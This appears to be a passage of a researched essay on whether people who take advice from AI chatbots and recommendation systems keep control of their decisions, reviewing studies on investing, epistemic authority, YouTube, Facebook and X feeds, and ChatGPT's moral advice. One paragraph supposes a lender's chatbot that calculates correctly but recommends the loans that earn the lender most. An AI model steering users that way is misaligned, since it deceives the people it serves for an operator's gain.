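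The study also covers a short period in one market, and a concentrated portfolio that does poorly over two quarters might do well over the next two. Some investors may have made requests for reasons the Sharpe ratio doesn't measure, such as avoiding an industry they disapprove of. The finding that the extra risk brought no extra return suggests that many investors hurt their results by interfering, but it doesn't show how much better they would have done if they hadn't.

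It is also not clear that these investors were resisting the AI's influence. Their odds of buying were 61.6 per cent higher when the conversation ended during market hours, and 43.2 per cent higher when the AI's tone was positive rather than neutral. The tone did not indicate a portfolio's quality. If the tone caused some of the purchases, it affected whether investors bought at all, even though they overruled the AI on which stocks to hold.

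### Preferring a human and following a machine

People who worry about over-reliance reply that a preference for human advice is weak evidence of what someone does after seeing a machine's advice. In a survey reported by InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*, 38 per cent of American respondents said that they would ideally combine AI with a financial adviser, and use the adviser to validate the AI's output. Their answers don't show whether they consult an adviser before acting on a chatbot's suggestion.

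People can also think less of AI advice and still follow it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much. In their own experiment on stocks, people whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. Some of that movement is unsurprising, because people who start further away have more room to move.

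The reply is less effective against Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants had money at stake in their choice. But those participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own for every remaining case, before seeing any of the forecasts. They couldn't start from the model's number or move part of the way towards it, as people with a chatbot usually can. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* notes that people are more willing to rely on automated advice when they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People who refuse to let a machine decide for them may therefore still take most of their answer from it.

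## The view that following a better adviser is reasonable

A patient who takes the tablets her doctor prescribes has rarely worked out for herself that they are the right ones. If she had meant to take nothing, she has given up her own plan entirely to follow the doctor's advice. Yet hardly anyone would say she has lost control of her health. She chose the doctor, she can leave him, and she is more likely to get well than if she treated herself.

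People who defend deference to machines think that much of what others call surrender is reasonable deference to a better adviser. They mean deference that the person can withdraw, which distinguishes it from disempowerment.

### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is someone better placed than oneself to find out the truth about some subject. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski popularised the idea in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) restates the book's main claim that when a person learns what an authority believes, that fact should replace her own reasons on the question rather than being added to them.

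Zagzebski argues that people are justified in believing an authority when they carefully judge that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working the matter out themselves. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which people should normally obey a directive if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. On her account, people who defer remain in charge, because governing their own beliefs conscientiously includes noticing that others know more than they do and believing them.

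The argument for replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgment, rather than just giving that judgment a lot of weight, is about accuracy. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, explains it with an authority who is 78 per cent confident. Suppose a doctor is that confident that a rash is an allergy, while the patient has her own reasons for doubting it. If she lets those reasons lower her confidence to 60 per cent, she no longer agrees with the person more likely to be right.

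That follows only if her reasons add nothing to the doctor's. If their errors are independent, even an adviser four times as precise as the person should get a weight of only 0.8, and adopting the adviser's number makes the average squared error 25 per cent higher than using the weighted average. Replacing her judgement with the doctor's is best if the doctor has already taken into account everything she knows, but patients often know things about their symptoms that they haven't mentioned.

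Zagzebski holds that trust in another person is a different kind of reason from evidence and doesn't combine with it. Even if this is right about doctors, it seems a poor fit for a machine that people follow because of its measured error rate, which is ordinary evidence.

It is also hard to know when to stop following an adviser. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, recalls Zagzebski's case of a doctor whose advice has always been sound and who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should obviously stop treating the doctor as an authority, but if the doctor's word has replaced the patient's own reasons, it is unclear what the patient would base that decision on. Jäger reports Thomas Grundmann's answer that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the subject, such as other doctors disagreeing or the doctor contradicting herself. This works well for 4,000 pills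 but helps less with a dose that is slightly too high, because nothing about it would prompt the patient to ask anyone else.

In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects that replacement gives especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. A nurse might have good grounds for a diagnosis and then hear a consultant confirm it. Under Zagzebski's rule, she should now believe it only because the consultant does, and set aside grounds she understood. According to Popowicz, Zagzebski accepts that people may have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons, and she prefers the first. But the nurse doesn't face that choice, because she can keep both her reasons and the true belief.

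Jennifer Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's thesis. Even this version allows people to disagree with an authority only in limited cases.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

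Zagzebski wrote about what authorities believe, and it is doubtful that a machine believes anything. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes this as a reason to drop belief from the definition of an authority. He thinks an authority should instead be defined as being in a better position to get the truth and able to help others get it, and that some AI systems could meet that standard.

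Lange nevertheless rejects replacement, because he thinks the usual objections apply with more force to AI. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, whereas many AI systems give no such sign. Their good record can also lead people to assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and hold back on any of these grounds:

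- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Lange presents this as an alternative to replacement. It treats the machine's output as one reason among others. In practice the two are similar, because someone who has none of the four grounds should believe the machine, as she would if she had replaced her own reasons. The important difference is the fourth ground, which lets her use her own reasons when the machine's output probably doesn't reflect them. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this deference, although some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

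Others deny that a machine can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, but that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer a similar objection by saying that the claim is only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require showing that it is an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which is mostly about people overestimating AI, still allows that a tool can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and cannot do.

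Whether to follow a machine's advice doesn't seem to depend on whether the machine understands anything. A parent is sensible to trust a thermometer over her own hand on a child's forehead, even though the thermometer understands nothing. The more practical question is whether people who can overrule a machine get better answers when they do.

### When overruling helps

Take a yes-or-no task. The machine is right with probability q. The person rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always produces a right one. The person's accuracy is then

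accuracy = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)d

The first term counts right answers the person leaves alone, and the second counts wrong answers she corrects. Someone who always follows the machine scores q, so overruling it helps only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if (1 − q)d is greater than qf.

Suppose she rejects 30 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. She is then six times as likely to reject an answer when it is wrong as when it is right. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

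| Machine's accuracy (q) | Answers she corrects | Answers she spoils | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 150 | 25 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 45 | 0.885 |
| 0.98 | 6 | 49 | 0.937 |

If the machine is right half the time, like the AI in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, her interventions raise her accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the same interventions leave her at 88.5 per cent, slightly worse than the 90 per cent she would get by always following it. The machine now gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so her interventions would help only if she were more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 98 per cent, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely. She is only six times as likely, so her interventions help only when the machine is right less than about 86 per cent of the time.

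She could also become more selective. If she rejected 3 per cent of the right answers and still caught 30 per cent of the wrong ones, she would reach 0.903 with the 90 per cent machine. That may be difficult, because the mistakes a good machine still makes may be the hardest to spot.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. With the 90 per cent machine, overruling is the better choice for her if letting a wrong answer through does more than one and a half times as much harm as spoiling a right one. A pilot or a doctor could easily be in that position.

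Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a case in which both kinds of error matter. A model monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had caught significantly more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct. In a randomised trial on live calls, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Dispatchers apparently tended to disregard the alerts.

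The dispatchers in the trial missed every arrest that the model missed, and others besides, so they could improve on the model only by rejecting its false alarms. This helps because an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to someone else. But the dispatchers also seem to have ignored correct alerts. Nobody has studied why, though Hildt suggests that poor training, lack of trust and the absence of any explanation may have contributed.

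### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The researchers expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

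Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended on whether the person or the AI was better. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study illustrate this. In the first, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with help from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. For every 100 reviews, they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. In the second, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with help from an AI that was also 73 per cent accurate. For every 100 pictures, they corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and her co-authors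 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This fits the formula, since skill at the task should raise d and lower f.

The results differed widely between experiments. The comparison also makes the standard a little too high, because the better performer was picked afterwards and luck helps decide which of two similar performers comes out ahead. The result for decisions doesn't carry over to creative work. In open-ended tasks such as writing, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two, although that gain could have been due to chance.

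Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't measure how the AI did by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

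These averages support following the machine's advice when the machine is better. They also suggest that over-reliance isn't the only risk, because a person who overrules a better machine can do harm while feeling responsible and alert. But the researchers had an answer key to show them afterwards which of the two was better, while a person deciding whether to follow a chatbot usually has to judge that beforehand.

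### Knowing how good the adviser is

A layperson can sometimes tell that an adviser is better without having the adviser's skills. For example, a patient who couldn't perform an operation can still compare the survival rates of two surgeons' patients. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant needs both competence and some sign of it that others can use to judge whether to rely on the informant. If a chatbot writes equally fluently about everything, its fluency is a poor sign of competence.

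An overall accuracy figure is not enough either, because the person needs to know q for the kind of question in front of her. Suppose the machine with 90 per cent accuracy is right 99 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 54 per cent of the time on the rest. Always following it scores 0.9. The person who rejects 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones scores 0.885 if she is willing to overrule the machine on any question. If she can recognise the weak fifth and overrules only there, she scores about 0.922. If she knows only the average, she does better by always following the machine, even though it is only slightly better than chance on some questions.

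### Values and interests

People also want more from advice than accuracy. Popowicz contrasts a layperson who asks a famous physicist about subatomic particles with a patient who asks her doctor what to do. The layperson has nothing to contribute, but the patient has to say whether she would prefer a shorter life in better health or the longest life possible, because medical knowledge can't tell the doctor that. The woman with the bonus was in the same position as the patient. The chatbot could be right about the interest on her loan. But there was no correct figure for what the holiday was worth to her, and so no q for that part of the question, which means that moving only halfway may have been exactly right.

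Zagzebski would not accept that limit, because she also defends authority in morality and religion, and thinks that people can recognise the wisest among them. A machine's record on such questions seems harder to establish, because testing a chatbot's moral advice requires an answer key, and whoever writes the key has already decided whose moral judgement to trust.

An adviser can also know the right answer and give a different one. Jäger's fullest definition requires an authority to be prepared, as well as able, to help the person reach her own goals. A lender's chatbot might calculate interest perfectly and still recommend the loan that earns the lender most. Its advice may be right for the user much less often than the system could manage, and the actual rate is what matters to her. If the operator made money on the weak fifth of the questions, the chatbot's overall record would still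 be 90 per cent, and that record would encourage her to follow its advice on exactly those questions. Its errors there would also all favour the operator, so they would not cancel out over time.

### When everyone follows the same machine

Following a better adviser can be best for each person but worse for a group. If 25 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person will be right more often, but the accuracy of the vote will fall to 90 per cent. Real groups lose less accuracy, because people who read the same books and news already make some of the same mistakes.

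The loss of independence matters even where nobody votes. Two doctors who are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of each other, will both be wrong about the same patient in 1 per cent. If both repeat the answers of one model with the same error rate, they will both be wrong in 10 per cent, and a second opinion will only repeat the first. This weakens the safeguards meant to make deference reasonable. Grundmann and Lange both tell people to reconsider when another authority disagrees, but an authority that relies on the same model will not disagree.

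Having a different model check an AI's work may not catch all its errors. GPT-based agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues had a Claude-based agent re-examine samples of that work. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those on which full papers to include, and it found no wrong figures in 30 papers. They don't take this as proof of accuracy, because models from different families may still make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits.

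## The view that recommendation systems lead by choosing what people see

People who think recommendation systems lead their users argue that users are free to choose only among the options the system shows them. Someone who opens YouTube can watch any video in the sidebar or close the page, but a recommendation system picked every video there. She probably doesn't think of clicking on one as taking advice, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a loan knows that she is asking for advice.

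The best-known version of this worry is political. As Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching, moving them from jogging to ultramarathons and from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants. Researchers call this a "rabbit hole". They use "filter bubble" for a milder problem, in which the system keeps showing people what they already agree with but nothing more extreme.

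This kind of influence is hard to measure with a judge-adviser experiment, because a person scrolling through a feed has no first answer to revise. Researchers instead compare people, or bots, that see different content.

### How the loop works

Companies publish few details of their systems, but most recommenders go through roughly the same steps. On a video site they look like this:

1. The system gathers candidates. It narrows the whole catalogue to perhaps a few hundred videos, such as new ones from channels the user follows and ones that people with similar histories watched.
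2. It predicts engagement. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end or comment on it, and combines these estimates into a score.
3. It ranks the candidates by score and shows the user the top few.
4. The user clicks on some videos, ignores others and eventually leaves.
5. The company retrains the model on these responses, and the next feed uses the new estimates.

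Users can respond only to what the system showed them, so the data used to retrain it reflect its earlier recommendations as well as people's tastes. A slight preference can therefore grow into a lopsided feed.

Suppose a woman clicks on 11 per cent of the boxing videos she sees and 10 per cent of the cooking videos, and these rates never change. A recommendation system starts by showing her equal numbers of each. After every 100 videos, it resets the mix to match her clicks. From the first 100 she clicks on an average of 5.5 boxing videos and 5 cooking videos, so boxing makes up 5.5/10.5, or 52.4 per cent, of the next 100. Each update multiplies the ratio of boxing to cooking by 1.1, so after n updates the ratio is 1.1ⁿ.

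| Updates | Boxing videos per 100 shown | Clicks on boxing | Clicks on cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 52.4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 72.2 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 87.1 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 94.6 | 10.4 | 0.5 |

After 20 updates she clicks on more than seven boxing videos for every cooking video. Anyone who saw only her clicks would conclude that she much prefers boxing to cooking, when she likes them almost equally. Boxing has gone from 52 to 88 per cent of what she watches, but the company has gained very little, since she now clicks on 10.9 videos per 100, compared with 10.5 at the start.

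The system could avoid the mistake about her tastes by dividing her clicks on each kind of video by the number of times it showed her that kind. Even with the correct rates, it would show her only boxing if it always chose the kind with the highest rate. Real systems usually add some variety, partly to find out what else people like, and this weakens the loop.

The woman's tastes stay the same throughout the example. The system has led her in that she watches different videos from the ones she would have picked from an even mix. Recommendations that also changed what she liked would be a larger kind of influence.

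### Ratings that pull opinions towards them

Many sites show a prediction beside each item, such as the number of stars the system expects the user to give it. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) reported three experiments on whether these predictions affect the ratings people then give. They altered the predictions people saw while rating films. People tended to rate towards the number shown, whether or not it was accurate, but they could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

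Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments with similarly distorted predictions. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, but the predicted rating they were shown still acted as an anchor, pulling their own ratings towards it. Adomavicius and colleagues report that the effect was linear over a range of distortions, so doubling the distortion roughly doubled the shift in ratings.

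These experiments support the view that recommendations can alter preferences, though a person's rating can change without their preference changing. Someone who can't decide between three stars and four may go with the displayed number without having enjoyed the programme any more. The evidence would be stronger if people who saw an inflated rating later chose to watch more of the same series.

Even if only the ratings change, the system uses them to make later recommendations. Cosley and colleagues point out that ratings influenced by recommendations may be less useful for recommending things to other people. They can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would have given three. If the prediction raises her rating to 3.5, the system records an error of half a star, when its real error was a whole star.

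### What people would have watched anyway

A company can easily overstate how much its recommender leads people if it counts every click on a recommendation as the recommender's effect. Estimates made this way, which is common, credit recommenders with 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended winter hat. She may have already wanted a hat, in which case she would have searched for one anyway. Crediting the recommender with her click is the same mistake as counting every agreement with a machine as following it.

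In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate users' choices from the recommender's. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom belonged to a group that watched far-right news. For each person, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

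The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed on the homepage longer. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, concluded that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they normally do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

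This is good evidence against the rabbit hole, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, but weaker evidence that the users were leading. The comparison is between what people watched and what the system would have picked for them, and we can't infer from either what they would have watched without recommendations. Similarly, if we knew only what the chatbot recommended to the woman with the bonus and what she paid, we couldn't tell how much the chatbot had changed her decision.

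Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that the recommender moderates people's viewing. This follows if recommendations pull people towards the average of what the system offers, because anyone still more partisan than that average would have been even more so without the pull. But people don't choose from the sidebar at random. If two of its 30 videos are far-right, a user might click on only those two, while a bot that picks at random will usually miss them. The system will then look moderate, even though it showed her two videos she might never have found herself.

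Other studies suggest that most people don't find such videos this way. Liu and colleagues cite research that found that most viewers of extreme channels already subscribed to channels with such content, and that many views of political videos came from links on other websites. Recommendations could still have introduced some of those viewers to those channels before they subscribed.

### From clicks to opinions

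Liu and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing comparison by randomly varying which recommendations people saw. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

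The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Someone who picked at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because more of the options leaned one way. So the conservatives shifted about as much as if they had no preferences, and the liberals shifted half as much.

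Their opinions hardly moved. Liu and colleagues scored people's views on the policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The slanted recommendations detectably changed opinions in only two groups, both in the same experiment. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05.

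The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by giving people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which became more extreme for only some of them. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's views. However, moderates' views did depend somewhat on whether the videos they watched were liberal or conservative.

People spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, so the experiments can't show what years of slanted recommendations would do, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that videos of about a minute have changed political attitudes in other experiments, so 23 minutes is not unreasonably short. It still seems a poor test of a loop that is supposed to work through repetition.

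Experiments on real feeds have run for longer. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) worked with Meta to replace some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

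Nyhan and colleagues (2023) went after the filter bubble directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For 23,377 Facebook users, they cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, which included dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. Reducing reshared posts didn't change political attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

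### Removing the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds for a week. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and the extension treated posts with at least four as polarising. It moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

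People who saw fewer polarising posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues describe each shift as equal to about three years of change in American attitudes. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as these estimates. In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported greater anger and sadness, but the study detected neither effect after the week had ended. Most participants (74.2 per cent) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

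The results may differ from those of the Facebook experiments because Piccardi and colleagues changed only the content they expected to polarise people. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes could cancel out. If uncivil posts and political posts both make people dislike the other party, a feed with fewer uncivil posts and more political ones might not change how people feel about that party.

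The experiment shows how a ranking can affect people, but it doesn't show how X's own ranking affects them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), in which Twitter users rated individual tweets, provides some evidence on that. Tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based algorithm made people feel worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. But people answered right after reading each tweet, and the feeling may not have lasted.

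### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who already used it. If a feed changes people mainly when they start using it, these experiments would miss the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

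People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to any of these views. That group was about three times as large, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the lack of effect.

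Gauthier and colleagues think the reason lies in the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, and switching it on made people more likely to follow conservative ones. These activists would keep appearing after someone switched the algorithm off, because a chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows. The researchers found that, at the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

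This makes it hard to say who was leading. People chose which accounts to follow and might well defend those choices, but many wouldn't have made them without the algorithm. The accounts they chose then kept shaping what they read, even in a feed that no algorithm ranked. Researchers who measured how closely that feed matched the chosen accounts would count the match as evidence of people's own preferences.

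Another possible explanation is that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed differed from the others in ways that made them react more strongly. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and still found the difference, but they couldn't rule out unrecorded traits such as a desire for control. Their results also come from one platform in one summer and seem to be due mostly to Republicans and independents.

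The conflicting results may depend more on the content people saw than on whether a study measured feelings or opinions. In one experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues varied people's exposure to hostile posts and changed how they felt about the other party within a week. In another, Gauthier and colleagues gave people a feed with more conservative posts. After seven weeks, people's views on Trump and Ukraine had shifted but their feelings about the other party had not, so feelings don't always change more easily than opinions.

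### Changing everyone's feed

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people and left everyone else's the same. When Guess and colleagues gave someone a chronological feed, her friends and the news outlets she followed were still writing for an audience that mostly saw algorithmic feeds. If angry headlines did well under the algorithm, outlets kept writing them, and she and the comparison group both saw them, just in a different order. The experiment therefore could not detect any effect the algorithm had on how people write.

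Economists call these general equilibrium effects, which appear only once everyone has adjusted to a change. They could make the total influence of recommenders much larger than the experiments suggest, or make a reform less effective than it was in an experiment. If X moved hostile posts down everyone's feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did for their participants, some writers would presumably become more civil and others would look for kinds of hostility that the language model didn't detect.

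Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. Paul writes in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube. If its recommendations radicalised one in 10,000 of them, that would be nearly 25,000 people. An experiment the size of Liu and colleagues' would be expected to include fewer than one of them.

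## Whether people know how far they have been moved

People who know they have taken advice can try to track how much difference it made. But they can only guess what they would have decided without it, and they may guess wrong.

The woman with the bonus can at least compare the 60 per cent she paid in with the 40 she had planned. She may still feel that the decision was her own because she found the chatbot's reasons convincing, and she would not be mistaken. Her feeling of control would be misleading if it depended on a false belief about the chatbot's influence, such as that she would have paid in 60 per cent anyway.

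### Judging a sacrifice with advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people have such false beliefs about a moral question. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of the six, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", whom people presumably took to be human.

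Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

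People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it, in both versions and with both labels. In the bridge version, the shift was large enough to change the majority's verdict. The label made no statistically significant difference, although the result was close to significant in the bridge version (p = 0.054), where ChatGPT seems to have influenced people less than the moral adviser did. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot therefore protected them little, if at all.

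When the researchers asked whether people would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. That many people could have been right, so the figure need not mean widespread self-deception. For example, if 45 in every 100 people would approve of the sacrifice unaided, 60 after reading an argument for it and 30 after reading one against it, then each argument changes 15 judgments in 100. The other 85 people can truthfully say that they would have judged the same without the advice.

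The better evidence comes from the people who said they would have judged differently without the advice. Krügel and colleagues reversed these people's judgments to work out what each group thought its unaided verdict would have been. Because they had assigned the advice at random, the groups' true unaided verdicts should have been about the same. The table continues the invented example.

| People out of 100 who approve of the sacrifice | Read an argument for it | Read an argument against it |
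|---|---|---|
| Actual judgments | 60 | 30 |
| Supposed unaided judgments, if people know exactly whether the advice changed their verdict | 45 | 45 |
| Supposed unaided judgments, if a random 20 per cent say they would have judged differently | 56 | 38 |

In the real data, a gap remained in all four comparisons and narrowed detectably in only one, when the moral adviser's advice concerned the bridge. So people could not remove the advice's influence from their judgments, and many seem to have mistaken a position they had just read for one they already held. Even random answers would have narrowed the gap, as the last row shows. The small groups, which averaged 96 people, therefore probably partly explain why no narrowing was detected in the other three comparisons.

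A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded most of their participants. They recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They set this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who took the advice in. But participants who had forgotten the advice may have guessed that it matched their own judgment. That guess would be right only for those who had agreed with the advice, so the rule would tend to keep them and drop those who had disagreed. The group that read an argument for the sacrifice would then include too many people who would have approved anyway, and some of the gap in the supposed unaided judgments would be real. Analysing all 1,851 people would show how much this matters.

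Participants thought other people were easier to influence than they were themselves. Only 67 per cent said the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others, so some of them must have been wrong.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up this work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's, and it also affected some non-moral decisions. It had less effect on judgments based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who worry a lot about making wrong decisions were more susceptible to both advisers, regardless of how much they trusted AI.

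### Whether disliking AI protects people

People who distrust AI might expect its advice to sway them less. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments in which the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested this with more than 1,250 people. Most participants first said they would rather get financial advice from a human than from an AI. They then made a preliminary investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount before gaining or losing real money.

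People moved about as far towards the AI's recommendations as towards the human's. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI.

Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular piece of advice. Someone might resent what AI is doing to her profession, for example, and still find its suggestion about her savings sensible. According to *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report from Ракурс, the researchers compare this to learning styles, where a student may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading.

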